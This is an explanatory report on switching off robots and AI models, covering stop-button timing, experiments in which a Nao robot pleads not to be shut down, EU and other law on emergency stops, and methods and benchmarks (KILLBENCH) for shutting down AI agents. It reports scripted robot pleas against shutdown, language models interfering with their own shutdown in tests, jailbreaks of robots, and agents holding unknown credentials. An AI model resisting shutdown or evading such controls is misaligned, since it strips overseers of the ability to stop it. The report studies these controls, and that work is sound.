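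The woman at the button had kept her hand over it from the start. She said afterwards that she had worried about shutting down the robot while a dancer was "having a great time", and had not been sure she had pressed the button properly. In another dance that day, an arm bumped a dancer's back, but the person at the button did not press it because she trusted, correctly, that the dancer was taking the risk on purpose. The group later discussed whether an expert in robotics or an expert in dance should hold the button. The first incident shows that a trained person with nothing else to do may still wait until the last moment, though one incident in an art project can't show how long people usually hesitate.

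The press itself is quick if the button is close. Collins (1989), in *Experimental Evaluation of Emergency Stop Buttons on Hand-Held Teach Pendants*, tested buttons on the hand-held units that programmers use. Once the hand had started moving, it took 0.11 to 0.12 seconds to press a large button on the front, and up to 0.17 seconds to press a small one on the side. For more distant buttons, Helander and colleagues use a formula called Fitts' law:

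T<sub>m</sub> = I × log₂(D/S + 0.5)

D is the distance to the button, S is its size, and I is a constant of about 0.07 to 0.12 seconds. Reaching a 4-centimetre button 60 centimetres away would take 0.28 to 0.47 seconds. If the button is on a wall five metres away, walking there adds about three seconds, so a factory will usually save more time by adding buttons than by improving the ones it has.

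### When a robot asks to stay on

Someone may have plenty of time to switch a robot off and still decide not to. Horstmann, Bock and colleagues (2018) studied this in *Do a robot's social skills and its objection discourage interactants*, using a small humanoid robot called Nao. Each participant spent about ten minutes with the robot, planning a week's activities and answering questions such as whether they preferred pizza or pasta. An experimenter in another room chose the robot's lines from a script. The robot joked and talked about itself with some participants and kept to the task with the others.

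The experimenter then told participants over a loudspeaker that they could switch the robot off if they liked. For about half of them, the robot followed a script in which it pleaded, "No! Please do not switch me off!" and said it was scared it would stay dark. The final sample was 85 people, nearly all students, with an average age of 23.

Of the 43 people who heard the plea, 13 left the robot on. Of the 42 who did not hear it, only one did. Whether the robot had been sociable made no significant difference to this choice. Those who did try to switch it off hesitated for an average of 10.0 seconds after a plea and 4.7 seconds without one. The four groups' averages were:

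| | Robot pleaded | Robot stayed silent |
|---|---|---|
| Sociable conversation | 6.2 seconds | 5.1 seconds |
| Businesslike conversation | 14.4 seconds | 4.3 seconds |

Horstmann and colleagues had expected the sociable robot's plea to have the most effect. They suggest that people needed time to make sense of a businesslike robot suddenly showing fear, because this clashed with their impression of it. Times varied widely among people who heard the businesslike robot plead, so a few very slow people may have raised the average a lot. Participants with a strong dislike of robots took about as long to switch the robot off whether or not it pleaded.

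The 14 people who left the robot on could give more than one reason. Eight felt sorry for it and six did not want to act against its will. Three said they had been given a free choice, two wondered whether the conversation would continue, two were afraid of doing something wrong, and one was surprised by the plea. One man wrote that "as a good human" you don't want to make anyone feel afraid.

The switch was also awkward to use. Of the 71 people who tried to turn the robot off, 35 needed more than one attempt and 11 needed help. They had to hold the button down, because a short press only produced a status report. This is a good argument for the rule that a single action must trigger an emergency stop.

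Nobody in this experiment was in danger, and the experimenter had only given participants the option of switching the robot off. In *Accepting a robot request contradicting a human instruction*, Őrsi, Kovács and Csukonyi (2024) describe a similar experiment in which participants were instructed to do it. They told 106 students beforehand to switch Nao off at the end of a task. When the students were about to do so, the robot asked them not to and said it was afraid of the dark. Thirty-five students (33%) did not switch it off, and the average decision took 19.6 seconds.

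The 33% includes people who told the experimenter they did not know what to do. They switched the robot off once the experimenter assured them it was safe, so many of the 35 were asking for advice rather than refusing. Every student heard the plea, so the experiment cannot show how many would have hesitated without it. Students who had supervised the robot were about as likely to leave it on as those who had worked with it as equals, but the supervisors who switched it off decided faster.

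In an older experiment, all 38 participants switched a robot off even though it begged them not to (Bartneck, van der Hoek and colleagues, 2007, *Daisy, Daisy, Give Me Your Answer Do!*). They had been told that switching it off would permanently erase its memory and personality. They took 34.5 seconds on average to do it if the robot had been clever and polite during a game, and 11.8 seconds if it had been neither. These two groups had only 8 and 11 members.

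The experiments suggest that a robot's plea to stay on delays people more reliably than it stops them. The experiments all took place in laboratories, mostly with students, and people who could see a robot hurting somebody would probably switch it off much faster. Manufacturers can easily leave pleas out of a script, but they would need to test a robot that gets its speech from a language model, because it might produce a plea that nobody wrote.

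### A shutdown that looks like a death

The way a robot moves as it loses power can also upset people. Oberlender and Erel (2025), in *It was Tragic*, asked 40 students to sort screws while a robotic arm on the table followed their movements as if it were interested. A researcher then asked them to switch the arm off to prevent overheating. For half the students, all the motors lost power at once, as they normally do, and the arm collapsed. For the other half, it slowly folded into itself before the motors shut off.

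Of the 20 students who saw the normal shutdown, 17 described it in negative terms such as "dying" or "lifeless". Only three of the 20 who saw the slow fold did so, and most of the others said something like "going to sleep". Eighteen students in the first group brought up changing the movement, and their suggestions were very similar to the slow fold, which they had not seen.

Oberlender and Erel advise designers to plan a robot's shutdown movement as carefully as the rest of its behaviour, even if the robot looks nothing like a person and has no social purpose. This is good advice for switching a robot off at the end of a shift, but it would be bad for an emergency stop, because the arm keeps moving until it has folded and somebody's hand may be in the way. A robot could have both a gentle off button and an abrupt emergency stop, as long as people can tell them apart in a panic.

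All 40 students switched the arm off, but the experiment did not measure whether an unpleasant shutdown makes people slower to do it again. The gentle shutdown might itself make people slower, because students who saw it rated the arm as more likeable, intelligent and lifelike, and Bartneck and colleagues found that people hesitated longer before switching off an agreeable, intelligent robot.

### Who should hold the switch at home?

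*The Effects of Stakeholder Perceptions on the Use of Humanoid Robots* reports a survey of 48 older people and 53 caregivers, who rated how far they agreed that an older person should be able to switch a care robot off, for instance for privacy or when friends visit. On a scale from 1 to 5, the older people's average was 4.5 and the caregivers' was 4.3. For having control over the robot in general, the averages were 4.6 and 4.2. The differences between the groups are statistically significant but small. Both groups strongly agreed, so the survey offers little support for taking the switch away from the older person.

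The older participants also agreed more strongly than the caregivers (4.6 versus 4.2) that a robot should switch itself back on after a set period, in case people forget to do it. A woman could switch her robot off for two hours while friends visited, and it would be running again by bedtime, ready to call for help if she fell. The timer must not apply to the emergency stop, though. If she stopped the robot because it was crushing her arm, it should stay off until a person resets it.

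It seems reasonable to let the older person control the everyday off switch, let caregivers see when the robot is off, and let anyone in the room use the emergency stop. Severe dementia makes this harder, since someone may switch the robot off in confusion or be unable to find the button when frightened. The older people in the survey lived in the community and attended day care, so their answers are a poor guide to what residents with severe dementia need.

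### Relying too much on the machine

Automation bias is the tendency to rely too heavily on a machine's judgement. A person may follow a machine's bad advice, or fail to act because the machine has raised no alarm. In the warehouse, the operator's screen might label an aisle as clear while the camera picture beside the label shows the kneeling worker. An operator who has seen ten thousand correct labels may not look at the picture. The European Union's AI Act names automation bias and requires that people overseeing high-risk systems be able to guard against it.

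Őrsi and colleagues describe an experiment by Saunderson and Nejat in which a robot got people to change their answers in a memory and attention task by suggesting different ones. The robot was more persuasive as an equal than as an authority figure. A robot that presents itself as a helpful colleague may therefore be harder to overrule than one that gives orders.

People also stop watching a machine that seldom fails. In March 2018 a self-driving Uber test car hit and killed Elaine Herzberg as she pushed a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. A safety driver sat behind the wheel to take over if necessary, but she was looking at her phone. US investigators concluded that an attentive driver would probably have had time to avoid the crash or make it less severe.

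Supervising many robots makes it much harder to notice a danger. Suppose one operator watches 20 warehouse robots, checking each one's camera picture for three seconds in turn. When a robot starts to do something dangerous, there is only a 5% chance that she is looking at it, and she will take about 27 seconds on average to see it. A robot moving at 1.5 metres per second could cover 40 metres in that time.

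The usual solution is to have the robots call for attention, but false alarms can take up most of the operator's time. If each of the 20 robots raises one every half hour and each takes a minute to check, she spends 40 minutes of every hour on them, and a real alarm has about a two-in-three chance of arriving while she is busy. She also depends on the robot to recognise that something is wrong, and a robot that has failed to see the worker will not call her. An operator this busy may start to approve everything, and in the off-switch game a robot gains nothing by deferring to someone who does that.

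### When the trigger has to be automatic

A person can stop a robot in time only if it is far enough away. The warehouse robot travels at 1.5 metres per second and needs about half a metre to stop, given the response and braking times used earlier. The table shows how much time somebody has to press the button after the robot turns towards the worker.

| Distance to the worker | Time left to press | Who could stop it |
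|---|---|---|
| 5 metres | 3.0 seconds | Someone as hesitant as the woman at the dance workshop |
| 3 metres | 1.65 seconds | Most attentive people with a button at hand |
| 1.5 metres | 0.65 seconds | An attentive person with average reactions, just |
| 1 metre | 0.3 seconds | At best, someone expecting the fault |
| 0.5 metres | None | Nobody |

A worker less than about three metres from the robot therefore needs a scanner or other sensor that stops the robot automatically. The worker needs one at any distance if the operator is watching 20 robots or if there is no operator.

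Fast robot arms leave even less time. *Vision-Based Safety System for Barrierless Human-Robot Collaboration* (2022) estimates that in the worst case an arm could hit a person in 0.086 seconds, about a third of the time people take to react to something they see. The system uses cameras to detect people entering a high-risk zone, and in tests the arm stopped within that time on average. But the timing started when the system sent its warning, so it excluded the time the cameras took to detect the person. The arm stopped quickly because its motors stayed powered and held it in place, so it would still need a separate emergency stop.

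Touch can also trigger a stop. In *Stretchable, Flexible, Scalable Smart Skin Sensors for Robotic Position and Force Estimation*, researchers connected a pressure-sensitive skin to a robot's emergency stop circuit, so that any contact would stop the robot. The skin took a reading 150 times a second, so a robot moving at 1.5 metres per second would travel a centimetre between readings. The robot in the tests moved at only 3 millimetres per second. Because the skin reacts only after contact, it can make an injury less severe but cannot prevent the collision.

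Automatic triggers miss dangers that their designers did not think to measure. The dancers' robots froze automatically whenever someone guided them past the manufacturer's limits on speed, position or force, which annoyed the dancers. But no automatic limit stopped the arm that was replaying the wrong recording as it approached the dancer's leg. Several people in the room could see that something was wrong, and one of them had to stop the arm.

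Benford and colleagues suggest that robots might learn to recognise such signs of unease in the people around them. Stiber, Taylor and Huang tried something similar in *Modeling Human Response to Robot Errors for Timely Error Detection* (2022), using software that monitored the faces of five people while a robot made mistakes. On average, their expressions changed at about the moment the mistake became visible, but the software took another six seconds to detect it. Some people also made similar faces when the robot did its job well.

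## What shutdown functions does the law already require of robots and high-risk AI?

The European Union and the United Kingdom already require an emergency stop on most industrial robots under general machinery rules. Robots sold for the home may not need one. The European Union has the most detailed rules, but they did not result from the best-known political call for kill switches in robots.

### The European Parliament's 2017 resolution

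*Robots need 'kill switches', warn Euro MPs* (2017) reported in January that members of the European Parliament wanted urgent rules for robots. Mady Delvaux, a Socialist member from Luxembourg, led the campaign. The full Parliament adopted a resolution on 16 February by 451 votes to 138, with 20 abstentions (European Parliament, *Civil law rules on robotics*, 2017).

The European Parliament (2017) addressed kill switches in an annex, under the heading "Licence for designers", which is a list of advice despite its name. It advised designers to include "obvious opt-out mechanisms (kill switches)" as long as these were consistent with "reasonable design objectives", so a designer could leave out a switch that got in the way of the product. The advice doesn't specify who can use the switch or what state it should leave the robot in. An opt-out is also not quite the same as a kill switch. A care-home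 resident who opts out of a robot's help at breakfast wants it to go away, but a kill switch might leave it standing beside the table.

The same annex contains a voluntary code of conduct for robotics engineers. Under one of its principles, reversibility, a robot should have a model of which actions it can undo and how, so that a user can go back to the last good stage of the work. This goes beyond a kill switch, since stopping the warehouse robot would not put back the boxes it had already thrown out.

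Parliament could not have made any of this binding by itself, because in the European Union the Commission normally proposes laws. The resolution asked the Commission for a directive on robotics. According to The Parliament Magazine, the Commission replied that EU law on robots already existed, in the Machinery Directive and the General Product Safety Directive among others. The Commission then took what Mahler (2024), in *Smart Robotics in the EU Legal Framework*, describes as a piecemeal approach, writing a new law on AI and updating older ones, including the law on machinery. Mahler calls the new machinery law a "limited and conservative" answer to Parliament's request. But it is binding, and its rules on stopping are much more specific than the designers' licence.

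### The stop button in the AI Act

Article 14 of the EU's 2024 AI Act requires human oversight of "high-risk" AI systems. The European Commission's *Article 14* gives the wording after the 2026 amendments. The provider, the company that puts the system on the market, must supply it so that the people overseeing it can intervene or "interrupt the system through a 'stop' button or a similar procedure". The system must then halt in a safe state.

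Article 14 is less strict than it sounds. The people overseeing the system must have these powers only "as appropriate and proportionate". The stop can be a procedure instead of a button, and the provider may leave some measures to the deployer, the organisation that uses the system. A warehouse might satisfy Article 14 with a written instruction telling the operator which command to send. But the requirement for a safe state is valuable because it rules out a stop that makes the robot drop whatever it is carrying.

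A robot's AI is high-risk if it meets two conditions. First, the AI must be a safety component of a product covered by certain EU safety laws, or be such a product itself. Second, the product must be one that an outside body has to assess before sale. (A separate list makes AI high-risk because of its use, such as identifying people at a distance, whether or not it is in a robot.)

The European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026) treat an AI system as a safety component if its provider intends it to prevent or reduce danger, as with AI that triggers a safe stop, or if its failure may endanger people, whatever its purpose. In the guidelines' example, AI that makes a household gas appliance burn more efficiently is a safety component if a fault in it could produce carbon monoxide. AI that only schedules the heating is not, because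 the worst result is a cold house or a higher bill.

In the warehouse, AI that detects people and brakes the wheels would be a safety component because of its purpose. The model that plans the robot's route might be one because its failure could endanger people. But the second condition could still keep the route planner out of the high-risk class, because the new machinery law requires an outside body to assess machine learning that performs a safety function, and planning a route is not a safety function. If a conventional scanner and relay protect people, the planner probably isn't high-risk. This gives manufacturers a reason to keep safety functions separate from the AI, as engineers recommend, but it also means that the AI Act may place few requirements on the part of the robot that makes most of the decisions.

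### What changed in 2026

The European Union's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) postponed the high-risk rules and stopped them from applying directly to most robots. It entered into force on 27 July 2026, according to White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act* (2026). Only a few articles of the AI Act now apply to machinery, and Article 14 is not one of them. The law firm Cooley explains that AI in machinery could otherwise have faced two sets of obligations. The change was proposed at short notice and long remained contentious, according to *Digital Omnibus on AI*, a notice from the German safety standards body KAN.

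The Commission must now add requirements for high-risk AI to the machinery law itself. These must reflect Article 14, give a consistent level of protection and apply by 2 August 2028. Until the Commission writes them, it will remain unclear whether robot manufacturers will have to provide the same "stop button or similar procedure" or meet a more precise requirement.

| Robot | Does Article 14 apply directly? | Date |
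|---|---|---|
| Warehouse robot with AI that detects people | No, but the machinery law must reflect it | By 2 August 2028 |
| Surgical robot with high-risk AI | Yes, unless the Commission limits it because medical-device law protects people as well | 2 August 2028 |
| Care robot that recognises emotions | Yes, for the emotion-recognition system | 2 December 2027 |
| Driverless car | No, vehicle law applies | None under Article 14 |

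The duty can be narrow. Stopping the care robot's emotion-recognition software, for example, might end the analysis of a resident's face while the robot kept walking towards her. The requirement for a button that lets her nurse stop the robot's legs would still come from the machinery law.

Older designs are also exempt. If a manufacturer lawfully sells one unit of a surgical robot before August 2028, it may keep selling new units of the same model without meeting the high-risk rules, as long as it does not significantly change the design. A hospital could therefore buy a new robot in 2030 that is exempt from Article 14, though medical-device law would still apply.

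### Does Article 14 make oversight effective?

Critics of Article 14 argue that it requires providers to make human oversight possible but doesn't specify what makes that oversight effective. More accurate systems make oversight less effective, because people trust them more and watch them less. Article 14 requires providers to enable overseers to remain aware of automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on a system's output, but awareness won't help much if one operator is watching 20 robots.

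A useful test of the stop button would measure how long people take to reach it, how often they press it when they should, and whether the robot comes to rest in time. The article contains no figures for any of these. Its defenders could fairly reply that one law covers insulin pumps, exam scoring and robots, so a single response time would not make sense. The specific figures have to come from standards and guidance.

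Guidance and standards so far offer little detail on stopping. In a non-binding guide to Article 14, Spain's AI supervision agency, AESIA (2025), interprets the stop requirement as a mechanism for deactivating the system, an associated procedure, or both. It then refers readers to general advice on how much autonomy to give the system. The guide also names a draft European standard on logging, transparency and human oversight, prEN 18229-1, which was still in development in December 2025.

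The guide is more helpful about automation bias. AESIA suggests a "forced error" mode in which the system makes deliberate mistakes during testing to see whether its overseers catch them. In the guide's example, an insulin system proposes the wrong dose and the doctor has to notice. A warehouse could similarly send a robot towards a dummy and time how long the operator takes to stop it. Unlike an inspection of the circuit, this would test the operator and the button together. AESIA limits the mode to test environments because a deliberate error in normal use could cause a real one. Operators would therefore know they were being tested and would probably do better than in normal work.

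### The Machinery Regulation

For most robots in Europe, the duty to fit an emergency stop comes from machinery law. A 1989 directive already required one, decades before the AI Act. The 2006 Machinery Directive applies until 19 January 2027, and *Regulation (EU) 2023/1230 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2023), known as the Machinery Regulation, replaces it the next day.

Annex III of the regulation requires one or more emergency stop devices that people can see and reach quickly. Its other requirements, such as a stop that adds no new risks and a reset that doesn't restart the machine, largely match ISO 13850, but the regulation makes them legally binding.

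The regulation also makes much the same two exceptions as the standard, for hand-held or hand-guided machines and for those on which an emergency stop would not reduce the risk. The manufacturer of a walking robot might claim the second exception because a humanoid falls over when it loses power. That argument would be weak if the robot could kneel before the power was cut, because a stop that worked this way would reduce the risk.

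Mahler notes that the regulation refers to machines with "self-evolving behaviour or logic" that operate with varying levels of autonomy, rather than using the words "robot" or "AI". The control system of such a machine must not cause it to act beyond its defined task and movement space. Software that makes safety decisions must record data about them, and the manufacturer must keep the data for a year. The machine must also be correctable at all times so that it stays safe.

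European machinery law comes closest to corrigibility in the manufacturer's duty to keep the machine correctable. That duty concerns what people can do to the machine, not how the machine tends to respond. Suppose a fleet of warehouse robots learned to favour aisles where nobody could reach their stop buttons. Each button would still pass inspection, but the manufacturer would struggle to show that it had kept the robots within their defined task, and the law would also require it to be able to correct them.

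The regulation also has a new section on machines that move around by themselves. CEN, the European standards body, lists the "supervisory function" among the changes from the old directive. HMS Networks, which sells industrial communication equipment, explains that a supervisor must be able to receive information from the machine remotely. Computer&Automation's *Forced to act* says the supervisor must also be able to stop and restart the machine safely or move it to a safe position. The machine must not operate if the supervisory function is not active, which is the legal counterpart of the heartbeat signal. However, the duty applies only "where relevant".

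Manufacturers can check most machines themselves before attaching the CE mark, which declares that a product meets EU rules. If machine learning performs a safety function, an independent organisation called a notified body must assess that part. National market surveillance authorities can test products already on sale and order recalls.

### Britain, the United States and China

Great Britain still uses rules based on the 2006 EU directive, so a manufacturer has much the same duty to fit an emergency stop. The Provision and Use of Work Equipment Regulations 1998 also require employers to provide readily accessible emergency stop controls where appropriate. A warehouse operator that blocks the button with racks can therefore be at fault even if the manufacturer met its own duties. Britain has no equivalent of Article 14. The Product Regulation and Metrology Act 2025 allows ministers to update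 product rules, so they could follow the EU's changes without a new act.

The United States has no federal rule requiring an emergency stop on every robot. OSHA has rules for particular machines and hazards. Under its construction rules, for instance, a conveyor must not be able to restart until someone resets the emergency stop switch. For robots, OSHA relies on its general rules for guarding machines and isolating their power, and on employers' general duty to keep workplaces free of recognised serious hazards. An inspector can cite an industry standard as evidence that a hazard was known and that a remedy existed. A manufacturer that ignores the standard has not broken any robot law, but its customers may be held responsible after an accident.

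A stricter approach might resemble the US consumer rule for walk-behind power mowers, which requires a control that stops the blade within three seconds after the user lets go of the handle. The rule specifies the hazard, the action and the time limit, so a laboratory can test any mower against it. The US has no equivalent rule for household robots. The Consumer Product Safety Commission can seek a recall if a robot proves dangerous, but by then somebody may have been hurt.

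Arizona and Texas require a driverless car to reach a minimal risk condition, such as stopping safely, if its driving system fails. California requires a self-driving car with an operator on board to have an easily accessible way to disengage the automated system. Since July 2026, California emergency officials have also been able to send a manufacturer an electronic message marking an area, and the manufacturer has two minutes to direct its fleet to leave or avoid it. This gives a public authority a form of remote control, but the cars keep moving. That makes sense when a fire engine needs the road, because cars that stopped on command would block it.

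Under Britain's Automated Vehicles Act 2024, a self-driving car may alert the person inside to take over, but it must be able to handle the situation safely if that person does not respond. The government plans to bring the full scheme into force in the second half of 2027.

China is moving quickly on standards for humanoids, but much of this work does not yet bind manufacturers. In early 2026 a committee under the industry ministry published a framework for standards on humanoid robots and embodied AI (AI that acts through a physical body), with safety and ethics as one branch. The framework lists the standards China intends to write, so it does not require anyone to fit a stop button. The draft ethics standard with a one-click switch for emotional behaviour is part of the same effort.

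In December 2025, China's internet regulator published draft rules for AI services that imitate human personality and build emotional relationships with users. Providers would have to offer an easy way out and end the interaction promptly when the user asks, whether by pressing a button or saying a keyword. The rules could apply to a talking companion robot, but ending the conversation would not necessarily make the robot physically safe.

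### Autonomous weapons

These laws mostly do not cover military robots. The Machinery Regulation excludes weapons and machinery specially designed for military or police purposes, and the AI Act does not apply to systems used only for military purposes.

The January 2023 edition of US Department of Defense Directive 3000.09, on autonomy in weapons, requires that commanders and operators be able to exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". A weapon's controls must give trained operators clear procedures for activating and deactivating its functions. If the weapon cannot complete an attack within the time and area its commander intended, it must end the attack or get further instructions before continuing. People must also be able to disengage or deactivate AI systems that behave in unintended ways.

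None of this guarantees that somebody can stop every attack once it has begun. The directive defines an autonomous weapon as one that, once activated, can select and engage targets without further action by an operator. It has a separate category, "operator-supervised", for autonomous weapons whose operators can step in and end an attack before the damage becomes unacceptable. An autonomous weapon can therefore comply with the directive without being operator-supervised, though senior officials must generally approve it before development and again before use.

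The difference matters most when a weapon loses radio contact. A warehouse robot can stop when its heartbeat signal disappears, but a missile-defence system that did the same would give an enemy a reason to jam the signal. When semi-autonomous weapons on uncrewed vehicles lose communications, the directive doesn't require them to shut down, but it bars them from selecting targets that an authorised operator had not already chosen. The directive is department policy rather than a statute, so the department can revise it without a vote in Congress.

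### A humanoid in a European home

Suppose a company outside Europe starts selling a walking humanoid robot to households in Germany in March 2027. The robot loads the dishwasher, carries laundry upstairs and connects to the owner's Wi-Fi. Would the law require it to have an emergency stop?

The legal requirements depend largely on whether the robot counts as a household appliance. The EU's Machinery Regulation excludes household appliances intended for domestic use if they come under the directives on low-voltage electrical equipment or radio equipment. A robot with Wi-Fi is radio equipment. The manufacturer could argue that a machine that does housework is a household appliance. An authority could reply that a 66-kilogram machine that walks, lifts and can learn new tasks is too different from appliances such as dishwashers to count as one. Both readings are arguable, and they lead to quite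 different duties.

| | If it is machinery | If it is a household appliance |
|---|---|---|
| Which rule requires a stop? | Annex III of the Machinery Regulation | No explicit rule, only general safety objectives |
| Who must provide it? | The manufacturer | The manufacturer, if its risk assessment calls for one |
| Who checks before sale? | The manufacturer, plus a notified body if machine learning performs a safety function | Usually the manufacturer alone |
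| Who checks afterwards? | German market surveillance authorities | The same authorities |
| Does Article 14 apply? | Not directly | Probably not |

If the robot is machinery, a notified body may have a lot to assess. A neural network that detects a toddler and stops the robot's legs performs a safety function, and a learned controller that makes the robot kneel when someone presses the stop button arguably does too. The importer must make sure that the manufacturer has carried out the assessment and attached the CE mark, but the owner has no duty to provide a kill switch.

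If the robot is an appliance, Article 14 probably does not apply because the robot does not meet the second condition for high-risk AI. Radio equipment sometimes needs an outside assessment, but under the 2026 amendments, an assessment required only for reasons such as radio interference does not count toward that condition. The European Commission expects many smart home appliances to fall outside the high-risk class, though it says that household use alone does not exclude a product.

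Even if Article 14 did apply, it would fit a private home badly. It describes how a provider supplies the system to a deployer, and the AI Act's definition of a deployer excludes people who use AI for personal, non-professional purposes. A care home that bought a humanoid would be a deployer, but a daughter who bought the same robot for her father would not, even though he might need the stop button more than anyone in the care home.

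The manufacturer would be sensible to fit an emergency stop whichever law applies. If the Commission clearly stated that mobile humanoids are machinery, manufacturers would have no incentive to argue otherwise, and careful ones would face little extra burden.

### Gaps in the rules for embodied AI

*Embodied AI* (Perlo, Robey and colleagues, 2025) reviewed policies in the United States, the European Union and Britain, and concluded that rules for industrial robots and autonomous vehicles do not cover all the risks from newer AI-controlled machines. It also found that the EU's AI Act and machinery rules overlapped confusingly. The 2026 amendments have since dealt with much of that overlap, but the replacement requirements for machinery are still to come.

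Perlo and colleagues say that existing rules suit highly autonomous, continuously learning systems poorly, because these systems are difficult to assess with the usual methods of safety testing. A notified body can test a humanoid in January and find that it kneels reliably, but by June the robot may have learned to carry laundry in a way that makes kneeling harder. The European Union's machinery rules treat some later changes as a "substantial modification", which can make whoever carried them out responsible as a manufacturer. But this covers only changes that the original manufacturer did not foresee or plan, so it may not cover changes in a robot that was sold to keep learning.

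The regulation partly addresses this by requiring the manufacturer to consider the machine's whole lifetime. Mahler points out that the risk assessment must cover the machine's intended evolution and its levels of autonomy. This is reasonable, but it requires the manufacturer to predict what the robot will learn, even though people buy learning robots so that nobody has to specify everything in advance.

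Deliberate misuse is another difficulty. Perlo and colleagues describe research in which people "jailbroke" robots controlled by language models, using carefully chosen instructions to get around the models' safeguards. An attacker could use this method to make a robot hit somebody. A stop circuit separate from the model could still halt the robot, but only if somebody other than the attacker was close enough to use it.

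Machinery law also deals almost entirely with safety. Mahler regards it as a foundation for wider rules on how people and robots interact. For example, an older woman may want her robot's cameras off while friends visit, but the emergency-stop rule gives her no right to an everyday off switch because she is in no danger. The resolution's "Licence for users" mentioned switching off video monitoring during intimate procedures, but neither that advice nor the line on kill switches was binding.

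Perlo and colleagues recommend compulsory testing and certification for embodied AI, clearer liability rules, and industry standards that would apply until legislation is in place. Certification of the stop function would have to be repeated after every major software update. An inspector could press the stop button on a few robots from each fleet while they carry their usual loads, then measure how far they travel before stopping and check whether they stay upright.

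## How could an AI model running on many computers be shut down, and who proposes to require it?

A company that runs an AI model on its own computers can usually stop it within seconds or minutes, but it cannot stop a copy that somebody else is running. American lawmakers have proposed three times since 2024 to require developers of frontier models to keep a way to shut the models down, but none of the proposals had become law by early December 2026.

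Suppose the warehouse has 50 robots and one model plans for all of them. The model is a large file of numbers, called weights, which its supplier has copied onto 200 servers in three data centres. Shutting the model down means ending inference, the process of running a trained model to produce outputs such as a robot's route, on all 200 servers. All 50 robots then stop receiving instructions at once. If the model sends ten seconds of instructions at a time, a robot moving at 1.5 metres per second may travel another 15 metres unless it brakes when it loses contact. A robot with its own copy of the model on board keeps working.

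### Where a shutdown can act

The quickest way to stop the model is through the serving software, which passes each robot's request to a free server and returns the answer. The supplier's staff can set it to reject new requests, and within seconds no robot gets a new plan. They can also cut off one warehouse while leaving a hospital connected, or disable only the model's ability to send commands to machinery.

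Serving software can also throttle a model, or slow it down. Chatbot users would just wait longer for an answer, but throttling may be dangerous when the model controls robots. If each of the 50 robots needs a new plan every two seconds and the servers supply plans at a tenth of that rate, each robot gets one every 20 seconds and could travel 30 metres on old information. Robots that depend on a remote model therefore need to slow down or stop when their plans are out of date.

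Stopping the serving software doesn't stop any copy of the model that the supplier doesn't serve, such as one that another cloud company offers under licence. It also doesn't stop programs that the model has already written and started on other machines, which can keep running without the model. A model with access to its supplier's systems might also be able to alter the serving software, and some language models have interfered with their own shutdown in tests.

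A company can also revoke the agent's credentials, the passwords and digital keys it needs to do anything outside its own servers. Suppose the robots accept only commands signed with the model's key. If the warehouse revokes the key, all 50 robots will reject the model's commands, whichever server they come from, including commands from a stolen copy that uses the same key. The warehouse can do this without waiting for the supplier.

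Revoking a key takes effect at the next command if the robot checks the key every time. Many computer systems save time by issuing temporary passes instead. If a pass lasts an hour, an agent keeps its access for half an hour on average after somebody decides to revoke it. One-minute passes would cut the average to 30 seconds, but a short breakdown in the system that issues them would then halt the warehouse. Designers of wireless stops face the same compromise when they choose how long a robot should wait for a missing heartbeat signal before stopping.

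An agent may also hold credentials that nobody knows about, such as a password it found in a file or the login for an account it opened under another name. A robot that runs the model on its own hardware needs no credentials to drive its wheels unless its designers require them.

Staff can also disconnect the data centre from the network, which almost immediately stops the model's answers from leaving, although the servers keep computing. Cutting the power stops the computing too, but staff have to switch off the backup batteries and generators as well, because these take over when the mains supply fails. Both methods work whatever the model's software is doing, so they are the closest equivalent to the relay and contactors in a robot's stop circuit.

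Cutting the power to a data centre could also disrupt banks and hospitals that rely on the same building. And engineers design large services to survive the loss of a data centre. When one site fails, the serving software sends its requests to the remaining sites, so every robot may keep working.

The slowest method is to disable the chips that the model runs on. Frontier models need thousands of specialised chips, and manufacturers could in principle build chips that run only with a current digital licence. If each licence lasted 30 days, a chip would keep working for 15 days on average after the authorities stopped renewing licences. This is far too slow to protect a worker from a robot, but it could shut down a data centre whose owner refused to cooperate. It would not work on chips sold without the feature or on models small enough to run on ordinary computers.

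Most of these methods don't work on open-weight models. A model with 70 billion weights, compressed to half a byte each, takes up 35 gigabytes and can be downloaded in about 47 minutes on a household connection of 100 megabits per second. The developer can remove the file from its website, but every downloaded copy still works. If the warehouse robots run such a model on board, only the warehouse's own stop command and the button on each robot can stop them, so even a very good shutdown system for models doesn't make the button unnecessary.

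### Can a signal from outside stop an agent?

Lee, Kim and Park (2025), in *Can We Stop Malicious AI?*, distinguish two kinds of kill switch. An internal switch changes the agent itself, for example its weights, its standing instructions or the software that runs it, and requires privileged access. An external switch acts only through the agent's surroundings, such as the web pages it reads, so the owner of a website could use one against a stranger's agent without access to the computers running it.

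Lee and colleagues built a benchmark, KILLBENCH, to measure whether external switches work on web agents, language models that browse websites and act on them. They gave the agents 550 prompts for harmful tasks, such as collecting people's personal details or looking for weaknesses in a website. They placed a stop signal on the second page each agent visited, then recorded whether the agent stopped at once, stopped partway or finished the task.

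Some agents refuse a harmful task before they see any signal, so the main measure leaves them out:

Conditional halt rate = K / (1 − R)

K is the share of all trials in which the agent stops as soon as it meets the signal, and R is the share in which it refuses beforehand. If the agent refuses beforehand in 40 of 100 trials and stops at the signal in 30, the rate is 0.3/0.6, or 50%.

The headline result is discouraging. Whether a signal stops an agent is a matter of probability and depends strongly on the underlying model, and none of the signals spared agents doing legitimate work. Lee and colleagues tested this with 250 harmless tasks and calculated how much legitimate work each signal cost:

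Cost per kill = (B<sub>0</sub> − B<sub>s</sub>) / K

B<sub>0</sub> is the success rate on harmless tasks without the signal, and B<sub>s</sub> is the rate with it. If a signal halts 80% of the harmful agents but reduces success on harmless tasks from 60% to 20%, the ratio is 0.4/0.8, so success on harmless tasks falls by half a percentage point for each percentage point of harmful agents halted. The halt rates are upper limits, because every agent in the benchmark that had not already refused saw the signal. A real agent might never visit the page, or its software might discard the signal before the model could read it.

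A signal of this kind isn't strictly a kill switch, because it works only if the agent reads it and complies. The warehouse equivalent would be a written request to stop, posted on the wall, which some robots would ignore and some that were working properly would obey.

Lee and colleagues argue that legal mandates for kill switches are unenforceable until tests show whether and when the switches work. The argument is strong for hostile agents on other people's computers, and KILLBENCH included an open-weight model with its safety training removed. It is weaker for a company shutting down its own servers, because that doesn't depend on the model complying. The company still needs to know where all its copies are running, which regular drills could establish.

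### California's "full shutdown" bill

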